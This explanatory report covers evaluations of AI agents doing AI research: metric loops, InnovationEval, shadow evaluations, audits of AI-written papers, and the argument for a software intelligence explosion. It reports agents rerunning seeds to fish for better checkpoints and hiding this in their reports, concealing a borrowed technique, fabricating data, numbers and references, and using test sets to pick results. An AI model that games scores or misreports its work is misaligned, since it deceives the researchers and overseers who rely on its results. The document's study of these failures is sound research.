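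The scoring program had worked correctly, and the agent hadn't hidden anything. The engineers then constrained the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. Across 15 runs and over 150 experiments, the agent still never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that tuning can't resolve the conflict between the three goals. Someone had to decide which target to relax, but the agent never asked whether the targets were feasible. It didn't question the evaluation setup either. In one run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the scoring program exceeded its time limit, until a person stepped in.

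The loop still produced large gains. In the clustering system, the final score was 2.1 times the hand-tuned one. In the other system, the agent worked on a single score, Recall@6, which measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books most similar to one they bought. Engineers had spent four weeks on the baseline of 3.79%, and the agent raised the score to about 6.9%, or 1.82 times the baseline.

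Having only one target may hide metric fixation, although Chandran and colleagues say the second system couldn't suffer from it for that reason. A system can raise Recall@6 by recommending books that customers would have bought anyway, and there would be no second score to reveal this. A loop that judges language models by loss alone has the same problem.

### What benchmarks add and what they cost

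Benchmarks can detect much of what loss misses, including gains from reinforcement learning and from better data. But they are noisier than loss, and they miss many small improvements that loss registers. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.35 but still assigns 0.40 to a wrong one. Its loss on the right answer falls from 1.74 to 1.51 bits, while its benchmark score stays the same because it still picks the wrong answer.

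The number of questions limits precision, as the number of examples does in a validation set. If exactly one of the two models is right on a tenth of the questions, detecting a gain of 0.1 percentage points would take about 400,000 questions. The random seed adds more noise, and Patel and Han trained with several seeds to reduce it.

Combining benchmarks into an index helps, but the index is still too coarse for judging single experiments. In Epoch's older table, the confidence interval for the August 2024 release of GPT-4o runs from 119.4 to 131.7. The width of that interval equals almost a year of progress at the 13.3 points a year that Ivanov measured for open models. An index is better suited to following the whole field. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* reports simulations with artificial data in which a doubling of the pace of progress was reliably detected within two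 to three months.

Contamination is a second weakness. Benchmark questions are often public, like the Kaggle solutions that an agent may recall, and Epoch warns that developers can optimise models for specific tests. Private code such as OpenAI's, or text newer than the training data, as in Ivanov's study, avoids most of this contamination. Research on training data carries a further risk, because an agent that keeps whichever web pages raise a benchmark score will tend to keep pages that resemble the benchmark's questions, even if it never sees the questions. The best safeguard is to hold back different benchmarks for a final check, as with a held-out test set.

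Saturation limits how long a benchmark stays useful, and the one that Li and colleagues' agent built without human direction was nearly saturated from the start. Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem with small models, which fail nearly every question before and after an improvement. Patel and Han could use easy questions because their models were small. Researchers have to replace benchmarks as models improve, and scores on the new ones aren't directly comparable with scores on the old ones. Loss doesn't saturate until it nears its irreducible part.

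Someone also has to choose how to score a benchmark. On SWE-CoWork, a coding benchmark that KIberblick describes, the best agents passed nearly two thirds of the individual tests but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks. A developer who wants finished software would care about the number of tasks solved, but a research agent could steadily raise the share of tests passed while solving hardly any more tasks.

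## How do agents fare at research that is more than raising a score?

In the loops described so far, a person had nearly always chosen the score before the agent started. Researchers often begin with only a question, and they have to think of an idea, choose an experiment to test it, interpret the result and judge whether it matters. Three evaluations from the second half of 2026 gave agents more of this work, and the agents did poorly in all three.

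### Looking for a technique that people had already found

Epoch AI built the first of them, InnovationEval, around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique from January 2026. After a model attempts a task, the training program shows it the attempt again with feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution, and the model recomputes the probability of each token in the attempt. Training then moves the model's original predictions towards the recomputed ones, so it learns which parts of the attempt were mistakes. Standard reinforcement learning instead gives the model one reward for the whole attempt.

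*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) compares SDPO with an improved version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. On competitive programming problems, a small model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers.

Epoch AI tested whether an agent could find a training technique as good as the one in the SDPO paper without having seen that paper (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing baseline. They had no internet access, and each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000 at $3 an hour. Some runs in the SDPO paper took about six hours on four GPUs, so the allowance would cover roughly 125 runs of that size.

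Only Sol improved on the baseline; Fable 5's technique didn't help. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%, or about 1.1 points if SDPO's gain is the 7.6 points on programming problems. Even this improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

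The agents' own accounts were much more favorable. When they struggled to make progress, both reran almost identical training runs, which could inflate their scores through seed noise. The transcripts show that both models were aware of this. Fable 5 wrote that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the metrics. Sol's report didn't mention them. Both agents also described their mechanisms at length, though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had built on.

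Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader could have checked every sentence, found nothing false, and still reached the wrong conclusion. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned the technique, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results, much as the weaker agents in the nanoGPT speedrun dropped good ideas after one unlucky seed. No model matched the original paper, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text, so carrying out an idea is a bottleneck too.

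InnovationEval covers one technique so far, and only two models attempted it without prior knowledge. The standard is also hard to meet, because Epoch AI picked a paper that had succeeded and most research ideas fail. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might well have found nothing comparable either.

### Agents that have to build their own metric

In InnovationEval the agents knew which numbers they had to raise. In FrontierML, a benchmark of 25 machine learning challenges that the start-up Synthetic Sciences presented in November 2026, agents can't see the criteria for the final result. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), an agent has 12 hours per challenge, H100 GPUs, tools for generating synthetic data, and collections of papers and datasets. It has to devise its own measure of progress, run experiments and decide how far to trust them. A hidden evaluation then scores the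 model or method it hands in.

The topics include reinforcement learning, self-distillation, and pretraining a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight in a network. An agent that builds a poor validation set for these topics can see its score rise for 12 hours and still fail. In autoresearch, the agent did not have to build its own validation, because Karpathy had written the scoring code and locked it.

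None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any challenge. Claude Fable 5.2 did best with an average normalised score of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That average doesn't mean Fable 5.2 solved half the challenges, and it doesn't show why an agent lost points. An agent may have measured its progress badly, or measured it well but had no good ideas. Synthetic Sciences released 15 of the challenges with complete records of what the agents did, so outsiders can investigate the reasons.

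Synthetic Sciences isn't a neutral party. YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences wants to hand every researcher an AI co-scientist* (2026) describes it as a two-person firm that builds AI agents for research, and the agents in FrontierML worked inside the firm's own virtual laboratory.

### Papers graded by people who knew the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and their team did without a numerical target altogether. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) they introduce what they call shadow evaluations, which work like this:

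1. The authors of an unpublished paper write down its central research question, without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent receives the question, six days, $3,000 for language model calls, GPU credits, and a computer with full internet access.
3. The agent runs its own experiments and writes a paper.
4. The original authors grade that paper as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference.

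The agent could not remember the findings or look them up, because they were unpublished. The two papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second looked for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted from what the model was prepared for. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work using OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents.

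The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Both graders also thought that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues trace it to five recurring failures:

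1. **Poor judgment about what counts as publishable.** The agents tested their ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
2. **Uncreative responses to flaws in the design.** When AI reviewers criticised an experiment, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.
3. **Ineffective backtracking.** The agent working on tables discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, and stuck to that line with more than 100 hours left.
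4. **Poor awareness of resources.** Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again.
5. **Instruction drift.** The agents lost track of explicit rules during the run. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

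To check that OpenClaw hadn't caused the failures, the team repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. Most of the failures recurred, but the budgeting error was reversed. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset that had drifted, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial drift.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in this test, and Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In InnovationEval, however, the same model hid its reruns. The two set-ups differ in many ways, an obvious one being that only InnovationEval gave Sol a number to beat.

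### Could an AI reviewer supply the missing score?

Open-ended research would fit into a keep-or-revert loop if a program could grade papers reliably. The agents had an automatic reviewer, a second copy of the model that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. It rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made.

The reviewer rejected both papers, and both deserved it, so the experiment can't show whether it would have recognised a good one. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for work that the authors rejected outright. It listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents then treated them all as about equally serious. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports despite the other reviewers' harsher verdicts.

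An expert can also write down in advance what a good answer must contain. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and a list of conditions that any submission had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and many also misreported their own experiments. The lists make grading easier, but each one requires a scientist who already knows the problem well.

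### Decisions that the loop never scores

The harder decisions in research fall outside a loop like autoresearch, and the three evaluations show agents going wrong there.

Someone has to choose what to measure. The personas agent hand-picked a few stylistic traits that its own reviewer described as "the friendliest possible case". A loop could have steadily raised a score on those traits without producing evidence about personas in general.

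Research also requires interpreting results, and negative ones are especially easy to misread. Suppose one of six ideas works, but a quick test on little data has only a 30% chance of revealing it. The agent will then see six failures about 70% of the time. It would also see six failures if none of the ideas worked, so this result is only weak evidence that none do. The agent working on tables nevertheless concluded that no internal signal of the model could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

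The importance of a finding is even harder to judge, because no experiment measures it. Experts also disagree about it. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

Agents do far better when researchers have already made these decisions. In FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley, an agent gets the code behind a published computer science paper with its main contribution deleted, and has five hours to write a replacement that beats the original. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The original researchers had already found a problem worth solving and built the surrounding system and the workloads to test it on. The agents may also have recalled some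 of the solutions, since the papers are public.

### How much weight can the results bear?

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn a weak accept or better. If that estimate was right, two rejections in a row would happen 49% of the time, so the verdicts alone are hardly evidence against it. Nine straight rejections would bring the probability below 5%, but each would require another unpublished paper, willing authors and days of expert grading. The low grades are more informative than the verdicts, as is the fact that all five runs, including two early trials and the repeat with Sol, failed in similar ways.

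The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they also had a stake, having spent months answering the same questions by their own methods. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* they say they would like future teams to include "adversarial collaborators" who disagree with them. Bias could have lowered the grades somewhat, but it can't explain the page counts, or why AI reviewers without that stake made many of the same objections.

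The set-up may also have held the agents back. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative-results papers. A bug in OpenClaw also reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and the agents lost some of their accumulated context with each reset.

A more serious problem is that the models tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are no longer the strongest. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Repeating a test on newer models isn't simple either, because a question stops being a fair test once its answer is public and enters the training data, as happened with SDPO. A validation set for a small language model doesn't have this problem.

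Newer models have mostly failed related tests too. Meta's Mini-Frontier-Lab, released on 6 December, turns the work of an AI laboratory into 29 tasks, from pretraining a model to serving a finished assistant. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* that only five of 464 attempts passed, and that the best agent, Fable 5.2, met the human expert standard in 3.4% of its attempts. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, which is broader than machine learning research. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

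A pass mark set at expert level can hide a lot of progress, though, because an agent that improves from a fifth of an expert's result to four fifths fails both times. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they write that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than those of a year ago.

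## How reliable are the papers that automated systems write?

Agents that optimize a single metric produce a program and a score, but agents that do open-ended research produce a paper, and most of its claims aren't covered by any score. Researchers have compared hundreds of these papers with the code and logs behind them and found many errors that can't be detected from the text alone. Rerunning the code would expose only some of these errors.

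### How The AI Scientist makes a paper

The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo. Its first version, from 2024, needed a person to supply a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and could only vary that program. A later version writes its own code. The journal Nature published the developers' account of both, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. A preprint with the same title, by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), lists the authors in a different order and describes the steps of the newer version in detail:

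1. A language model proposes research ideas in a given field, each with a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, to avoid repeating published work.
2. A model writes a simple program to test the idea. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. The system grows a tree of variants of that program in four stages. It gets a prototype running, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter (ablation). After each stage, a language model picks the variant from which the next stage starts.
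4. The system draws figures, and a model that can read images criticises them. Experiments with misleading plots go back for repair.
5. A language model fills in a conference template from the notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
6. A program called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews under the guidelines of the NeurIPS conference and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

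The system takes from several hours to more than 15 to produce one paper. Unlike autoresearch, which has locked scoring code, the system chooses its own metrics. A language model picks them right after the idea, and the main experiments start once the program beats a baseline on them.

### What one successful manuscript shows

Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts written by an AI system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned. The other two scored below the threshold.

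The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The workshop's theme was deep learning ideas that hadn't worked, which suited a system whose ideas often fail, and the successful manuscript reported a negative result. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference.

People also chose which manuscripts to submit. No one edited the text or code, but team members picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking among other things that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, at a higher total cost, but a user who doesn't filter would also get the other papers it produced.

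Three submissions are too few to establish a success rate. A standard 95% interval for one success in three attempts is about 1% to 91%. If each selected manuscript had a 20% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 49% of the time. The result shows that such a system can produce a text that workshop reviewers rate as acceptable, but not how often the findings are right.

A more recent success depended more on people. Researchers used a system called The Agentic Scientist to automate parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, and they thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript. ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted it as a main conference talk. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes the system as a tool in that project and says the human authors remain responsible for the paper's claims.

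### A referee that passes half the rejected papers

Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on past ICLR submissions and found it about as accurate as human reviewers. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected. The program reached 66% on papers from 2025, which could not have been in its language model's training data. Human reviewers also reached 66% in a NeurIPS test with two committees.

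Human reviewers and the program tend to make opposite mistakes, however. The human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected and rejected 52% of those they should have accepted. The program wrongly accepted 52% and wrongly rejected 17%. If 10 papers out of 100 deserved acceptance, human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones at these rates, while the program would accept about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones. That makes the program a poor filter for a system that can write hundreds of papers.

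### From experiment to false claim

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the 2024 version of the system with GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to make recommender systems use less energy and gave it two of their own ideas as examples. The system added ten more and labelled all twelve as new, although several were well known. One was micro-batching, an established way of feeding training data to a model in small portions. Beel and colleagues blame the novelty check, which matches keywords and doesn't analyse what earlier papers did.

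Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced manuscripts, at a cost of about $6 each, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. One still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system's own reviewer rejected all seven but missed the most serious flaws. Its rejections were weak evidence of poor quality, since it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

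That version used models that are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. But one of the experiments, on e-fold cross-validation, which was one of the two ideas that Beel and colleagues had supplied, is still the clearest illustration of how a false claim comes about.

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation averages the scores over k splits of the data, so ten splits take ten training runs. E-fold cross-validation stops early, after e runs, when the average seems to have settled. It saves energy, and at best its estimate comes close to that of the full procedure. The experiment went like this:

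1. The system labelled the idea as new, although papers on it existed under exactly that name in the database it had searched.
2. It planned to test e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code left e at 2 every time.
3. It did not rerun the k-fold baseline, so it had no proper comparison.
4. In the results, e-fold cross-validation appeared to perform better than k-fold. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because the method can only save energy.

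Rerunning this code would only repeat the test at e = 2. To find the error, a person has to know what the method is for, read the code and notice that the baseline is missing.

Other claims in the manuscripts fail for simpler reasons. In one manuscript, the system presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of an energy-efficient algorithm, though memory use had gone up. It did not report how much training time varied between runs, so the one-second difference could easily be noise.

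### Errors that disappear from the finished paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested the second version of The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that no model could have seen in training. In one test they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so a model evaluated on them could hardly score above 80% or 70%. Four of The AI Scientist's 20 runs reported 97% to 100%. The system had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with examples it had made up, and some of the papers didn't mention this.

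In another test, Luo and colleagues offered the systems five finished candidates, ranked by training and validation scores, to see which result they would report. When the test scores followed the same order, The AI Scientist never picked the lowest-ranked candidate. When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, giving that candidate the best one, the system picked it in 49% of 200 trials. The system was in effect using the test set as a second validation set, and a reader who sees one good test score can't know how many others it passed over.

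The AI Scientist also chose easier benchmarks when it could see the best previous scores, taking 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could find such flaws. For each of four kinds of flaw, they collected 200 projects, half of them flawed, and planted some of the flaws by hand. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when given the logs and code.

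### ResearchArena: the same papers with and without their code

The largest comparison of this kind is ResearchArena, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Cornell describe in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They tested three general-purpose agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). They gave each agent short guidelines and a computer science topic, and left the idea, experiments and writing to the agent. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

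Zhang and colleagues judged every paper in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI program that sees only the manuscript, scored it from 0 to 10. Then the three agents reviewed it with access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the human authors inspected the paper, the files and the reviews. For comparison, the text-only reviewer also scored 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025:

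| Papers | Text-only score | Share the text-only reviewer would accept | Score from reviewers who also saw the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | 76% | – |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | 52% | – |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

Claude Code's papers score as well as an average human submission when the automated reviewer judges only the text. But this reviewer scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. A score of 5.45 is therefore almost no evidence of quality. The automated reviewer also rewarded plausible ideas and polished framing without checking the experiments, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on it alone.

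Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could see the files. Part of the drop may have come from the change of reviewer, since the two kinds of review used different programs and instructions. The agents also differed in how strictly they reviewed. For the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst authors. The stronger evidence comes from the human inspection, which found three main failures: results the agents made up, experiments too small to support a conclusion, and experiments that departed from the plan.

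| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Codex wrote the most honest papers of the three systems, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper and often called the result a pilot study, for example a test of one frozen model on one small set of images. Kimi Code planned 13 and spent the least time, about four hours per paper. Both kinds of AI reviewer counted candour about negative results as a strength, which human reviewers would not have done. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference.

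Zhang and colleagues also tested whether faster chips would help. They repeated the eight topics that needed GPUs with Codex on H100s, much faster than the original A6000s. The average score was 4.26, compared with 4.51 before, and they conclude that the agents' ability to design experiments is the limit and not compute. (The paper gives the new hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another.)

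Yamada and colleagues found the opposite for The AI Scientist, whose papers scored higher when it ran more experiments. The two results are compatible because a longer search gives a system more results to choose from, whereas a faster chip doesn't help an agent that plans a small study anyway. The AI Scientist's scores also came from its own text-only reviewer. The H100 test covered only Codex, which planned the fewest experiments of the three agents, so more compute might still help an agent that planned better ones. The H100 result is consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which Opus 4.8 left more than half of its budget unspent.

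Newer work suggests that these failures extend beyond three agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) examines 800 research attempts by eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks in seven fields. The core failures appeared in all eight combinations, but the rate of fabrication varied widely. A laboratory can therefore reduce fabricated results considerably by its choice of system, but it must still expect weak experiments.

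### Where the errors enter

Such a system writes a paper in many steps, and each step works from a summary of the one before. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) at Google checked where these summaries differ from the evidence. They had five systems write 75 papers about five problems in computer systems, such as sharing work among GPUs. They reran the submitted code with the official scoring program, looked up every reference, and had language models compare each method section with the code.

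Papers written by automated systems can report reproducible scores and still be unreliable in other ways. For a system called DeepScientist, 11 of 12 reported scores could be reproduced, but only 5 of 15 method sections matched the code, and 42 of 201 references did not exist.

The errors that Zhang's and Meng's teams documented enter at different points, and a rerun catches few of them:

| Point of entry | Documented error | Would rerunning the code reveal it? |
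|---|---|---|
| Choice of baseline | A study of data cleaning omitted the closest earlier method, so nobody could tell whether it was new or better | No |
| Experiment | A program drew its "results" at random around figures written into the code | No, the new figures would look similar |
| Scope | A paper on compilers reported 87 test programs, but the files supported only 20 | Only if someone counts them |
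| Choice of result | A paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79 | Yes |
| Interpretation | A paper treated a cost as a score where higher is better, so the worst result looked like the best | Only if someone knows what the metric means |
| Method section | A paper described a fast way of estimating costs, while the code ran the full simulation every time | No, the score came out within 3% |

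In the fourth case, a paper written by The AI Scientist, the log was correct and both numbers came from real runs. The system's writing model received summaries from all four stages of the search and used the most favourable score, which came from an ablation run. Judging by its label, that run left out part of the method, which seems to have worked better without it. Four of the system's seven failed score checks came from mixing up runs in this way.

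None of these audits examined human-written papers, which contain such mistakes too, so they can't show how much worse the automated systems' papers are. Meng and colleagues write that every system matched or beat human experts on all five problems, but in their own results AutoResearchClaw and AI-Researcher did worse than the experts on the problem about the cost of moving data between clouds.

### What checking the files can do

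Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any paper that an AI system produced. The evidence supports this, since several of the worst errors are visible only in the logs and code. Providing them also takes authors little effort, because an automated system can record everything it does.

A competent person still has to read the files. Luo's auditor, with full access, caught 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 20 of 100 papers were flawed, the auditor would catch about 16 of them and miss four, and it would also flag about 24 sound papers. A person would then have to sort through the 40 or so flagged papers.

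Language models also judge the same code differently. In Meng's audit, three papers from different systems used the same trick, shuffling the contents of a table to raise a score without solving the problem. A panel of five AI judges, deciding by majority, caught one paper, but only two judges flagged the second and one flagged the third.

The alternative is to prevent errors while the system writes. Meng's own system, also called ScientistOne, attaches each claim in a draft to its source, such as a line in the experiment log, and a program checks the claim against that source before the paper is finished. In the audit, all 12 of its scores were confirmed, none of its 337 references was invented, and 14 of 15 method sections matched the code. The remaining paper described a search guided by a language model, but its code never called one. The same team designed the system and the audit, so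 the audit tests what the system was built to get right.

Tracing numbers to a log also can't show whether a comparison is fair or a conclusion is too strong. An AI reviewer gave the system's three papers on one problem scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10, and Meng and colleagues attribute the low scores to overstated wording, which their checker doesn't cover. In the e-fold case, such a checker could have confirmed every number and still missed the false claim.

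The remaining option is for people to check the papers, but their time is expensive. If a careful reading takes four hours and costs $400, as assumed earlier, checking one ResearchArena paper costs about 44 times as much as producing it. A specialist who also goes through the logs needs far longer.

On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Its moderators only screen papers. Even under this cap, a specialist who spent four hours reading each paper carefully would need a full working day to read one submitter's papers for the month.

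## Could automatic scoring let AI software improve itself without more hardware?

If specialists had to read everything that agents produce, their reading speed would limit the pace of automated research. The argument for a software-only takeoff assumes that programs can do the checking instead, so that AI systems can keep improving their own software without waiting for people.

### More researchers on the same chips

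Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The loop works like this:

1. AI systems become able to do the whole job of a human AI researcher.
2. A developer runs thousands of copies on the chips it already has.
3. The copies find better algorithms and better training data, so it takes less compute to train and run a model of a given ability.
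4. The same chips can then run more copies, or a smarter model, and the next improvements come sooner.

If a developer's chips can run 10,000 copies and the software becomes twice as efficient, they can run 20,000.

But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The loop speeds up only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to outweigh this difficulty. According to Eth and Davidson, this requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the software's efficiency.

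Researchers write this condition as r > 1, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. For efficiency to double once more, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile, the chips are running twice as many researchers. Together this gives:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

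At r = 1 every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.5 each takes 79% as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 each takes 35% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the loop goes as follows:

| r | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that 20,000 copies get twice as much done as 10,000, and that the software is far from any physical limit. The table's results depend heavily on a number that nobody knows well.

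### Estimating r from past progress

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a common estimate divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Epoch AI collected estimates of software progress that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

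If research inputs grow threefold a year, which is only an assumption, the best guess gives r = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the ends of the range give 0.6 and 3.6. Published estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson objected that these estimates rely on a figure of threefold software progress a year, which they consider too low.

The estimates of progress may also be too high. Most of them measure ability by benchmark scores, which developers can tune their models to raise. Some assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption alone could make one well-known estimate up to nine times too fast. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out gains from post-training, because developers publish so little about the compute they use for it.

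### How much of the work waits for people?

The loop above has no people in it. In practice, some work would still wait for them, such as reading code for gamed results or deciding whether a finding matters. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the speed-up of the whole is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (f) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
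|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 0.99 | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured f for a whole laboratory, but they show why easy checking matters so much to the argument. With 90% of the work already a hundred times faster, making that work instantaneous would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. Automating half of the remaining 10% would raise it to almost 17.

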